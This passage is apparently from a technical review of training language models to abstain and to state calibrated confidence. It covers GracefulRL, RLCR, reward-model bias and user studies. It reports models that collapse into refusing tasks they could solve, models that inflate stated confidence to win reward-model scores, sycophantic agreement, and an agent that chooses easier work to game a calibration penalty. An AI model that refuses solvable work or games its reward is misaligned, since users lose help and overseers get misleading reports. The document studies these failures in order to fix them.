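A model at the start of training fails most tasks and can't yet tell which ones it will solve. Suppose it succeeds on 20% of its attempts and the fallback always works. Any t above 0.2 then makes the fallback better on average, so training pushes the model to use the fallback for every task, including those it could have learned to solve. Once the model stops attempting tasks, it has no successes to learn from.

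Arora and colleagues demonstrated this with SafeMaze, a navigation task on a 15 × 15 grid. A network with 4 million parameters earns 1 for reaching the goal, t for reaching a nearby safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Every maze has a route to the goal within the 50-step limit, so a perfect player would never use the safe square.

They trained the network with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. At t = 0.4, both methods reached 100% fallback within a few updates. The model earned 0.4 per maze from then on, when 1 was possible. With RLOO they also tried other values:

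| Reward for the safe square | Result with RLOO |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fallback drops towards zero and errors stay high |
| 0.2 | Some success, but it soon levels off and fallback is the most common outcome |
| 0.3 and every higher value tested | Rapid collapse to constant fallback |

The value 0.2 was close to the network's initial success rate, which fits the explanation above. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behavior, didn't help. At t = 0.4, every bonus strength tested ended in constant fallback, except the strongest with RLOO, which ended in constant error.

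Since the useful value of t depends on the current success rate, a developer could raise t as the model improves. Arora and colleagues tried this by setting t to a fixed fraction of the success rate. This gave usable results in the maze, but on mathematics problems the models stopped abstaining. A 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose to about 30%, then fell below 0.5% around step 850. Towards the end of training, the model was wrong on about 57% of its attempts.

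### Why a collapsed model doesn't recover

Let S, F and E be the model's probabilities of success, fallback and error on a task. The expected reward is S + tF. Training follows its gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest. For each outcome, the gradient of the probability equals the probability times a vector of limited length, so ∇S = Su and ∇E = Ev for some vectors u and v. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the gradient of the expected reward is

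(1 − t)Su − tEv.

Both terms approach zero as the probability of fallback approaches 1. When the model falls back 99% of the time, S and E add up to only 0.01, so training barely changes the model, however much more a success would earn than a fallback.

Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient vanishes in the same way when the model is almost certain to make an error or to succeed. The result therefore explains why a model stays in a collapsed state better than how it collapsed. The comparison between t and the early success rate explains how it collapsed.

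Their remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − t) ln S + t ln(1 − E).

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, by either succeeding or falling back. At t = 0 only success counts. The logarithm cancels the factor that made the gradient vanish, since the gradient of ln S is ∇S/S = u. As the system comes close to always falling back, the gradient of the whole objective approaches (1 − t)u, which does not shrink as long as some change to the parameters would still make success more likely.

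The algorithm works on a group of N attempts at the same task:

1. Count the successes, Nₛ, and the attempts that avoided an error, Nₐ.
2. Give each success (1 − t)/(Nₛ + ε) + t/(Nₐ + ε), each fallback t/(Nₐ + ε), and each error 0. The small constant ε reduces noise when successes are rare.
3. Subtract the group's average to get each attempt's advantage.

Suppose t = 0.4, N = 32 and ε = 0. A single success among 31 fallbacks gets an advantage of about 0.58 under both GracefulRL and the ordinary three-outcome reward minus the group average. In a group with 16 successes and 16 errors, each success gets 0.50 from the ordinary reward but only 0.03 from GracefulRL. GracefulRL therefore gives rare successes far more influence on training, relative to common ones, than the ordinary reward does.

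This works only if the group contains a success. The proof uses the exact gradient, but a real training run has to estimate it from samples. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 97% of groups of 32 contain no success, and training on those groups can only teach it to prefer fallback over error. In the maze at t = 0.8, GracefulRL ended up always falling back with 16 or 32 attempts per group, but still succeeded sometimes with 64. A developer who wants a very cautious model needs larger groups, which require more compute.

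GracefulRL also changes the optimum. Suppose an attempt at a question succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in an error, and the model attempts the question a fraction a of the time. Then S = ap and E = a(1 − p), and the objective is highest at

a = (1 − t)/(1 − p),

or at a = 1 when this exceeds 1. The model should still always try when p is above t. Below t, the three-outcome reward favors never trying, but GracefulRL favors trying some of the time. At t = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it would attempt the question 40% of the time and be wrong 20% of the time. These extra attempts keep the model learning, and the user pays for them in errors. On questions the model almost never solves, groups without a success should push it closer to full abstention than the formula suggests.

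### Results in mathematics and Minesweeper

For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained a single model at five values of t, from 0 to 0.8, and added a sentence to each problem to indicate the value. These sentences range from an instruction to attempt an answer even if unsure, at t = 0, to an instruction to be careful and avoid guessing, at t = 0.8. This is close to an open rubric, although the stakes are in words instead of numbers.

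On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, raising t from 0 to 0.8 cut Qwen3-4B's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered its success rate by only 3.1 points. Both settings used the same trained model with different instructions, so the comparison shows how well the model adjusts its caution, but doesn't measure how much performance is lost by training for abstention instead of only for correctness.

Despite the large drop in errors, at most two-thirds of the answers the model gave at t = 0.8 were right, which is short of the 80% threshold. Its error rate at t = 0 was 79.1%, so its success rate was at most 20.9% there and at most 17.8% at t = 0.8. Under the three-outcome reward with t = 0.8, it would earn no more than 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 a model would earn by never answering. Part of the shortfall could come from the changed objective, which tolerates some attempts below the threshold,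 and part from AIME being harder than most of the training problems. The cautious setting may still suit many users, depending on how serious an error is for them.

The ordinary method failed again on mathematics, where Qwen3-1.7B trained with RLOO at t = 0.4 ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%, which gives an average of about 0.44 under the three-outcome reward, compared with 0.40 for constant abstention. Because these averages are so close, a developer has to track success, abstention and error separately to notice that a model has stopped answering.

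Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with RLCR plus a threshold, where the model answers only if its stated confidence is high enough. Across mathematics tests and at both model sizes, GracefulRL had more successes at the same error rate. This is evidence for the whole training method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention instead of a stated probability. RLCR used RLOO, without the logarithmic objective that gives rare successes more influence, and the larger model lost accuracy late in its RLCR training. The smaller RLCR model stated only three confidence levels, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which left few thresholds to choose from. Arora and colleagues suggest that training the calibration reward with a similar logarithmic objective might preserve more accuracy. That experiment would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of rewarding abstention.

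The caution carried over to some other subjects. AbstentionBench mixes answerable questions with ones that have no reliable answer, for example because of a false premise or missing information. It scores abstention by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The 4-billion-parameter model's average F1 over 20 datasets rose from 0.472 at t = 0.2 to 0.677 at t = 0.8, against 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. But 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so abstaining on all of them would give an F1 of about 0.62 over the pooled questions, and the advantage of t = 0.8 over always abstaining is probably small.

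When the model abstains, it often gives a reason, such as failing to recall a technique or running out of time. The prompts set no time limit, so a user shouldn't take every stated reason literally.

Minesweeper tests a series of decisions instead of a single answer. The board has 36 cells and six mines. Clearing every safe cell is a success, revealing a mine is an error, and reaching the turn limit without doing either is a fallback. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles with 8 turns and tested it on 500 puzzles with 12. The baseline method, MaxRL, does not reward fallback.

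| Method | t | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At t = 0.5, GracefulRL's error rate was 11 points lower than MaxRL's and its success rate was 10 points higher, while the fallback rate barely changed, so the model was not simply giving up on games it would have lost. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe leads the model to positions from which it can still win. They also found that MaxRL made errors much more often late in the game, when a risky move was the only way left to get any reward. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each setting had only one training run and the success rate did not improve at t = 0.25.

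### What each reward teaches

A three-outcome reward teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below a single threshold t. If t = 0.5, the model should answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure, and the reward gives it no incentive to show the difference. RLCR's reward can be written as an average of such rewards over many thresholds, so it rewards a model for distinguishing 51% from 99%.

Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. To measure calibration, they told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. They cite *TruthRL*, *Honesty over Accuracy* and *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* as earlier proposals for rewarding abstention.

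| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Abstention, t = 0.5 | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

After abstention training, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance. Its AUROC rose above 0.50, even though the training did not reward stated confidence. The stated confidences were still far too high, and their Brier score was much worse than if the model had always stated its average accuracy. On six unfamiliar datasets, the abstention model had an ECE of 0.35, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

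This test favors RLCR because it measures a skill that only RLCR trained. It doesn't measure how well the abstention model chose when to abstain, which is what its reward trained it to do. A fair test would also let both models abstain and compare their errors at equal success rates, as Arora and colleagues did on mathematics, but with the same training algorithm for both.

Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding abstention can suppress exploration, since a model that learns to decline difficult questions may stop attempting them. Yet their abstention model did not collapse into constant abstention. The untrained model answered 39.7% of the test questions correctly, and probably fewer of the training questions, because two-thirds of those lacked evidence. By the reasoning from the maze, t = 0.5 should therefore have made constant abstention attractive. The model may have learned early which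 questions to decline, because a missing paragraph is easy to notice, and kept practicing on the rest. Or the untrained model may have rarely abstained, which would have given it time to improve before abstention became common. Arora and colleagues describe the ordinary method as sensitive to both the starting model and the value of t, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the method will work for another model or task.

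The choice also depends on who sets the threshold. With a well-calibrated probability, each user can apply a different threshold to the same model, and a developer can change it without retraining. A model trained at a single t has its threshold built in, and the five instructions in GracefulRL only partly restore the flexibility. But an agent that can predict that a task will probably fail still needs to learn how to leave a database in a safe state, and it has to practice that fallback as part of the task.

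### How often deployed models decline

Kalai and colleagues tested four models released in 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring rule. They then added a consistency check: the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The rates below are calculated from the average scores they published for error penalties of 0 and 1, so rounding could shift the wrong and declined rates by a point or two.

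| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut errors for every model and lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty that Kalai and colleagues tried, including zero. (At zero penalty they used a version that picks the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

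Stating the rule also helped without the check. When abstaining earned half credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models could adjust their caution, but they didn't adjust it enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

These rates do not show what reward a developer used in training. A reward for abstaining could explain why Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more often than the others, but so could examples of polite refusals in its training data or a different default setting. Kalai and colleagues point out that they did not run a controlled comparison between models. Instructions alone can also change the rates a great deal. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose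 from 37% to 46%.

Even if a developer did use a three-outcome reward, nobody could infer t from the table. The threshold determines whether the model answers a borderline question, while the table gives averages over all questions. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on about 55% of the questions it answered. A model with t = 0.5 could produce that figure if its confidence in most answers was close to the threshold, and so could a model with t = 0.2 that had high confidence in some answers and low confidence in many others. OpenAI's published guidance doesn't specify t for its own models either. As Kalai and colleagues note, it ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't assign them numerical values.

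## Calibration and helpfulness in open-ended answers

A program can check a birthday or a sum but not whether a cover letter is persuasive or an explanation is helpful, so for open-ended requests developers usually take the task reward from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to score the chosen answer higher by minimizing −ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the model predicts that raters would choose it 73% of the time. Training an AI system on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

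A correctness-only reward ignores stated confidence, but a reward model scores the whole answer, so confident wording can raise the score even before a developer adds a calibration reward. Long answers also make many claims, and a single confidence number can't cover them all. The event that q refers to becomes unclear too. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models how certain they were that an answer was "accurate or helpful", but an answer can be accurate without being helpful.

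### Reward models favor confident wording

Part of the problem comes from the raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human comparisons that developers use in training and found that raters were biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

Leng and colleagues showed that reward models have a similar bias. They took about 3,000 answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a line to each answer stating a random confidence, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the option named on the left. The last column shows results for the third model after a correction described below.

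| Option | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO | Llama-3 reward model | Llama-3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer, no confidence stated | 8% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
| High confidence, both copies of the chosen answer | 97% | 60% | 97% | 64% |
| High confidence, both copies of the rejected answer | 87% | 59% | 94% | 38% |
| Rejected answer at high confidence, against chosen answer at low | 59% | 36% | 52% | 31% |

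Although the numbers were random, they made ArmoRM score the worse answer higher in 59% of pairs, up from 8%. The bias was milder in Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the model's probabilities can then serve as reward scores.

A language model trained on ArmoRM's scores can get higher scores by always claiming high confidence. Leng and colleagues used CommonsenseQA to compare two models before and after RLHF or DPO. The earlier versions stated a range of confidence levels, while the later ones mostly stated levels near the top of the scale.

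### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO, and tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, with a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each answer. The reward model learns to score the high-confidence version higher for the chosen answer and the low-confidence version higher for the rejected one.

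The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. The training program removes the confidence line, gets a score r for the rest of the answer, and keeps a running average m of these scores. If the model stated confidence q, its reward is

r + w(r − m)(q − 0.5), with w = 2.

Higher confidence from the model therefore increases the reward for an answer that scores above average and reduces it for one that scores below average.

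Like the calibration weight k, the weight w has an upper limit. Improving an answer by one point raises the reward by 1 + w(q − 0.5), which at w = 2 equals 2q, the same as the reward gap between right and wrong answers under RLCR. At any larger w, a model that states very low confidence would earn more by giving a worse answer. At w = 2 and zero confidence, the reward is m regardless of the answer's quality, so the model has no incentive to improve it. This probably did little harm because only a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence, and all other prompts kept the ordinary reward.

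PPO-C gives a model no incentive to report intermediate probabilities, because its reward is linear in the reported confidence, q. The model does best by reporting 100% if it expects to score above average and 0% if it expects to score below. PPO-M has a similar weakness, since its comparisons only teach the reward model whether high or low confidence suits an answer. A model that perfectly optimized either reward would report only high or low confidence, and never an intermediate value such as 60%.

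### Effects on calibration and helpfulness

The table shows results averaged over six question sets, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and the models reasoned before answering. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure general helpfulness on open-ended requests. "PPO, asked for confidence" is a control that adds the confidence prompts but keeps the uncorrected reward model.

| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
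|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before RLHF | 58.3% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 64.4% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO, asked for confidence | 63.9% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 66.1% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 65.8% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B, before RLHF | 61.8% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 63.4% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO, asked for confidence | 63.8% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
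| PPO-M | 63.5% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 64.3% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Both corrections lowered ECE without lowering average accuracy. Some helpfulness scores rose slightly and others fell slightly, with no sign of a consistent decline. But these benchmarks don't require answers to include a confidence level, and language models do the grading. The results show that the training didn't damage ordinary answers, but they don't show whether users like answers with calibrated confidence.

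Leng and colleagues also report higher AUROC. On these averages, Mistral's AUROC was higher than after ordinary PPO, but Llama's was not. Llama's confidence fell overall but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

The averages also give little support to their claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, since Llama's ECE fell as its accuracy rose. The control, which included confidence statements in training and scored them with the uncorrected reward model, is better evidence of the reward model's influence. Llama's ECE was 0.05 higher in the control than under ordinary PPO, and its AUROC fell to 0.54. Mistral's ECE did not rise in the same comparison.

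The same idea worked better with DPO. Leng and colleagues took a version of Mistral already trained with DPO and trained it further on both ordinary preference pairs and pairs that differed only in stated confidence. Average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, while the MT-Bench score barely changed and the Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4 to 15.9. Training on the ordinary pairs alone lowered ECE to 0.24 and raised AUROC to 0.61, so the confidence pairs account for only part of the improvement.

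### The bias in newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the bias against hedged answers persists in five reward models, including the leader of the RewardBench2 ranking. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

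Their correction changes the reward model's internal state. They subtract the average state over direct answers from the average over hedged answers, then remove the component along the resulting direction before the model computes a score. Afterwards, the models tended to score the direct version higher on questions where they could identify the right answer and the hedged version higher where they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

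The correction can also remove useful information. In a second test, Fein and colleagues tried low, medium and high confidence labels on each answer. They then measured the correlation between the label that scored highest and whether the reward model had identified the right answer. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. A developer would have to tune the strength for each reward model, then train a language model on the corrected scores to find out whether its own confidence improves.

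### Agreement with the user

Reward models also favor answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest. The five models then favored the suggested answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction didn't solve this, because it reduced both useful and harmful agreement.

A model that learns to endorse users' mistakes might also become overconfident, but the direct evidence for this is weak. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. Agreement earned +1, contradiction −1 and hedging +0.2, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the resulting model's ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version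 fine-tuned on correct answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and 0.41).

The word "collapse" in the title therefore greatly overstates the result. The 95% interval for the original model's ECE runs from 0.075 to 0.126, so the test couldn't have detected an increase of 0.006. The training may also have been too weak. Before it started, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts, and if all four answers in a group contradict the user, they all get the same agreement reward and the model learns nothing from it. Sahoo also measured the probabilities of the answer options on standard test questions, not the confidence a model states when a user insists on something false, which is the more worrying case.

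Sahoo then fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on 200 held-out questions. ECE fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the one trained on correct answers. Sahoo interprets the gap between them as lasting damage, but the original model ended at 0.060, worse than either.

### Many claims in one answer

A biography might get the birthplace right and the date wrong. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, therefore train a model to split its answer into separate claims and state a confidence for each. They first tried a joint reward. With c equal to 1 for a claim that the evidence supports and 0 otherwise, it sums

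c + 1 − (q − c)² − ε

over all the claims, where ε is a fixed cost per claim that discourages padding (0.6 in the main experiments). This is the RLCR reward for each claim, plus a constant.

Calibration hardly improved. About 95% of the confidences ended above 0.9, and the calibration part of the reward rose and fell with the factual part throughout training. GRPO gives one advantage to a whole response, and responses to the same prompt contain different claims, so differences in factual content affect the advantage much more than differences in calibration do. Suppose two responses each contain 20 claims stated at 95% confidence, with 16 correct in the first and 12 in the second. The first receives 4 more for correctness and 3.6 more from the calibration term. If it had instead stated 85% confidence in its four false claims, its reward would have been only 0.72 higher.

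The gain from better calibration also shrinks as claims become more accurate. If 84% of claims are true, stating 95% confidence in each worsens the average Brier score by only about 0.012 compared with stating 84%.

Liu and Wang therefore separate the training into stages:

1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 examples with corrected confidences. GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the model's reasoning.
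2. For each prompt, the model writes four responses, and the program selects the one with the worst Brier score. A 70-billion-parameter model rewrites its confidences to match the evidence but leaves the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten version.
3. GRPO rewards c − ε per claim, with masking to keep this reward away from the confidence tokens.

When the trained model answers a question, the system drops claims below 80% confidence and writes the final answer from the rest. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a set of prompts that often lead models to state false facts.

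| Training | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 responses per prompt | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 16 responses, rebalanced | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| Calibration only, GRPO | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| After stage 2 (DPO) | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| After stage 3 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

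The rebalanced joint reward gives extra weight in its Brier term to false claims, which become rare as training proceeds. It came within 0.5 points of the staged method's accuracy and had a slightly better Brier score. The main advantage of separate stages is therefore a higher AUROC, 0.667 against 0.621.

Separation alone didn't produce that gain, since calibration-only GRPO didn't change AUROC. Liu and Wang conclude that the training method matters too, because DPO compares responses with the same claims and different confidences. But the DPO stage also used confidences rewritten by a much larger model that saw the evidence, and the joint reward had no such help. Giving both methods the same corrected examples would show how much the larger model contributed.

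Confidences also bunch together outside long answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of mathematics problems before calibration training. Training with a calibration reward, which had few low confidences to reinforce, then lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC.

Another flaw in the joint reward is that it adds a constant for every claim, which encourages the model to make more claims. The constant would make no difference if the reward scored only a single answer. When the model reports its confidence honestly, a claim with probability p of being true adds p² + 0.4 to the expected reward, so even a claim that is certain to be false adds 0.4 if it is given zero confidence. Without the constant, a claim would raise the expected reward only if p were above 77%. Accuracy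 rose under the joint reward, so the model evidently didn't fill its answers with falsehoods, and a relevance check limited padding. A developer who copies the formula should still remove the constant.

### Accuracy against coverage

The full method produced more accurate claims than L2RF, a competing method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance but ignores confidence, on three benchmarks: 84.4% against 77.1% on FactBench, 90.2% against 79.4% on LongFact, and 65.9% against 47.1% on Biography. The 39.9% gain the paper reports on Biography is relative, and equals 18.8 percentage points. On Biography, the untrained model was slightly better calibrated than the full method, with an ECE of 0.124 against 0.189 and an AUROC of 0.691 against 0.676. Liu and Wang attribute this to the untrained model's uniformly low confidence, which could explain the ECE but not the AUROC.

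Some of the accuracy probably comes from leaving claims out. Stage 2 doesn't reward new or better claims, yet accuracy on FactBench rose by 4.4 points. This may be because the confidences became more informative, so the 80% cut-off removed more false claims. Calibration-only GRPO didn't improve AUROC, and accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

Leaving out uncertain claims can lower recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. Two settings control this. The first is ε, which plays the same role for each claim as the abstention reward t. In stage 3, including a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true is above ε. At ε = 1, a true claim adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts 1, so the model can't gain by including anything. Liu and Wang found the best range of trade-offs at ε = 0.6 and overly cautious answers at ε = 1. The second setting is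 the confidence cut-off, which a user can raise for more accuracy or lower for more recall without retraining the model.

They report that this range of trade-offs beats both the untrained model and L2RF, with recall close to the untrained model's. The curve combines accuracy averaged over three benchmarks with recall from a fourth, FactRBench. Because the accuracy and recall at each point come from different sets of answers, the curve is better evidence for the general direction of the trade-off than for exactly how much recall changes with accuracy.

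### Fewer claims, vaguer claims and more hedging

A model can become more cautious in three ways, and an accuracy score for claims doesn't distinguish them well. Liu and Wang's example prompt includes a good case about a clash between police and strikers in Chicago in 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators gets a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed several gets 0.95.

| Change to "police killed two demonstrators" | Accuracy of claims | Recall |
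|---|---|---|
| Fewer claims: leave it out | Rises if the claim was probably false | Falls if it was true |
| Vaguer claims: "several demonstrators" | Rises | May not change, if the grader accepts the looser version |
| More hedging: "two, though I'm not certain" | No change, if the grader ignores the hedge | No change |

Vagueness is the easiest of these losses to miss. At ε = 0.6, the average reward is −0.2 for the exact claim and +0.35 for the vague one, and the reward gives no credit for precision. A model could keep the same number of claims and raise its accuracy while its answers became less informative. Sometimes the vaguer claim is the right one, as it seems to be here, where sources disagree about the number. A developer can only see what changed by matching claims between the old and new answers and marking each one as dropped, made vaguer or qualified.

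Hedging removes the least information because it leaves the claim for the reader to check, but graders penalize it. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven language models graded hedged and confident versions of the same job interview answers. Every model scored the hedged versions lower, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. One hedged answer includes the claim that Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows, mainly concerns the worst case. The confident version drops "mainly", which makes it less accurate. Rewarding a model with helpfulness scores from such a grader would push it to drop useful qualifications.

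### How people use hedged answers

Expressing uncertainty in an answer can lower people's trust in it while improving their decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. If raters prefer systems they have more confidence in, a reward model trained on their preferences will penalize the wording that helped participants answer correctly.

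Calibration and helpfulness don't have to conflict. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty raised trust and satisfaction as well as accuracy. The benefit seems to depend on that reliability. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a shared task by adding hedges to all of an AI system's incorrect turns and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% to 74%). If correct and incorrect turns were equally common, people would have correctly accepted or rejected 70% of them instead of 60%.

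When the system's own uncertainty determined where hedges were placed, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the errors it flagged and by 18.4 points on correct turns, though neither change was statistically significant. Badly placed hedges may therefore do about as much harm as good.

Current models' hedges are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Asking models to state their confidence may not help either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing authors' ages, and for five of the six, stated confidence was no use in telling which answers were right. Readers lose little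 by ignoring hedges and confidence statements like these, but they may also ignore more informative ones. Zhou and colleagues found that users rely heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers express certainty.

The effect of numerical confidence scores also depends on their quality. Cabitza's *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports that well-calibrated scores raised decision accuracy by 20% among 184 people solving logic puzzles with advice from an AI system. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) displayed a language model's uncertainty without selecting for its quality and found no such gain. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong.

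| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Clicked a source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| One score per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | no significant change |
| One score per reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | no significant change |

None of the differences in the number of correct answers was significant. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, and showing a score for each step made them check sources less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step scores as a substitute for checking, which would be reasonable only if the scores were reliable. Showing one score per answer or one per step also lowered participants' confidence in their own answers.

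## When the system can influence what it forecasts

An agent that carries out tasks, such as repairing software, often chooses what to attempt and how. If it also states its chance of success, it can increase its calibration reward by judging that chance more accurately or by choosing work whose outcome is easier to predict.

Suppose an agent must choose between two projects. Project A has a 60% chance of success, and a success is worth 1. Project B has a 95% chance of success, and a success is worth 0.5. The agent knows both probabilities and reports them honestly. For a project that succeeds with probability p and is worth v if it does, the agent's expected reward is pv − kp(1 − p). This is the question-answering formula with the first term multiplied by v.

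| Calibration weight k | Expected reward, project A | Expected reward, project B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.475 |
| 0.125 | 0.570 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | 0.480 | 0.451 |
| 0.65 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.4275 |

On task reward alone, A scores 0.125 higher than B. But A's average Brier penalty is 0.24 and B's is 0.0475, so B has the higher total reward once the penalty weight k exceeds 0.125/0.1925, or about 0.65. This is well below 1, the highest safe weight for plain question answering. At k = 1 the agent picks B, and the developer loses about a fifth of the value it would get from A. The usual measures would not show this loss, because the success rate rises from 60% to 95%, the Brier score improves and the ECE stays at zero.

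### Why the earlier limit doesn't protect project A

The limit of 1 guarantees that an honest model never earns more from an option that is less likely to succeed. That guarantee still holds here, since B is more likely to succeed. B would also be the best option if every success were worth the same, but here some successes are worth more than others.

Keeping k at or below the smallest value of a success, here 0.5, prevents deliberate failure. In this example it also keeps A's total reward above B's, but that depends partly on the numbers chosen. If B were worth 0.6, its expected task reward would be 0.57, only 0.03 below A's, and B would earn more total reward at any k above about 0.16.

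Because p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, an honest agent will accept a lower average return in exchange for a steadier one, and k sets how much it will give up. Some users might want that caution, but a developer who added the Brier score to get honest confidence estimates probably didn't intend it.

### Acting to make a forecast come true

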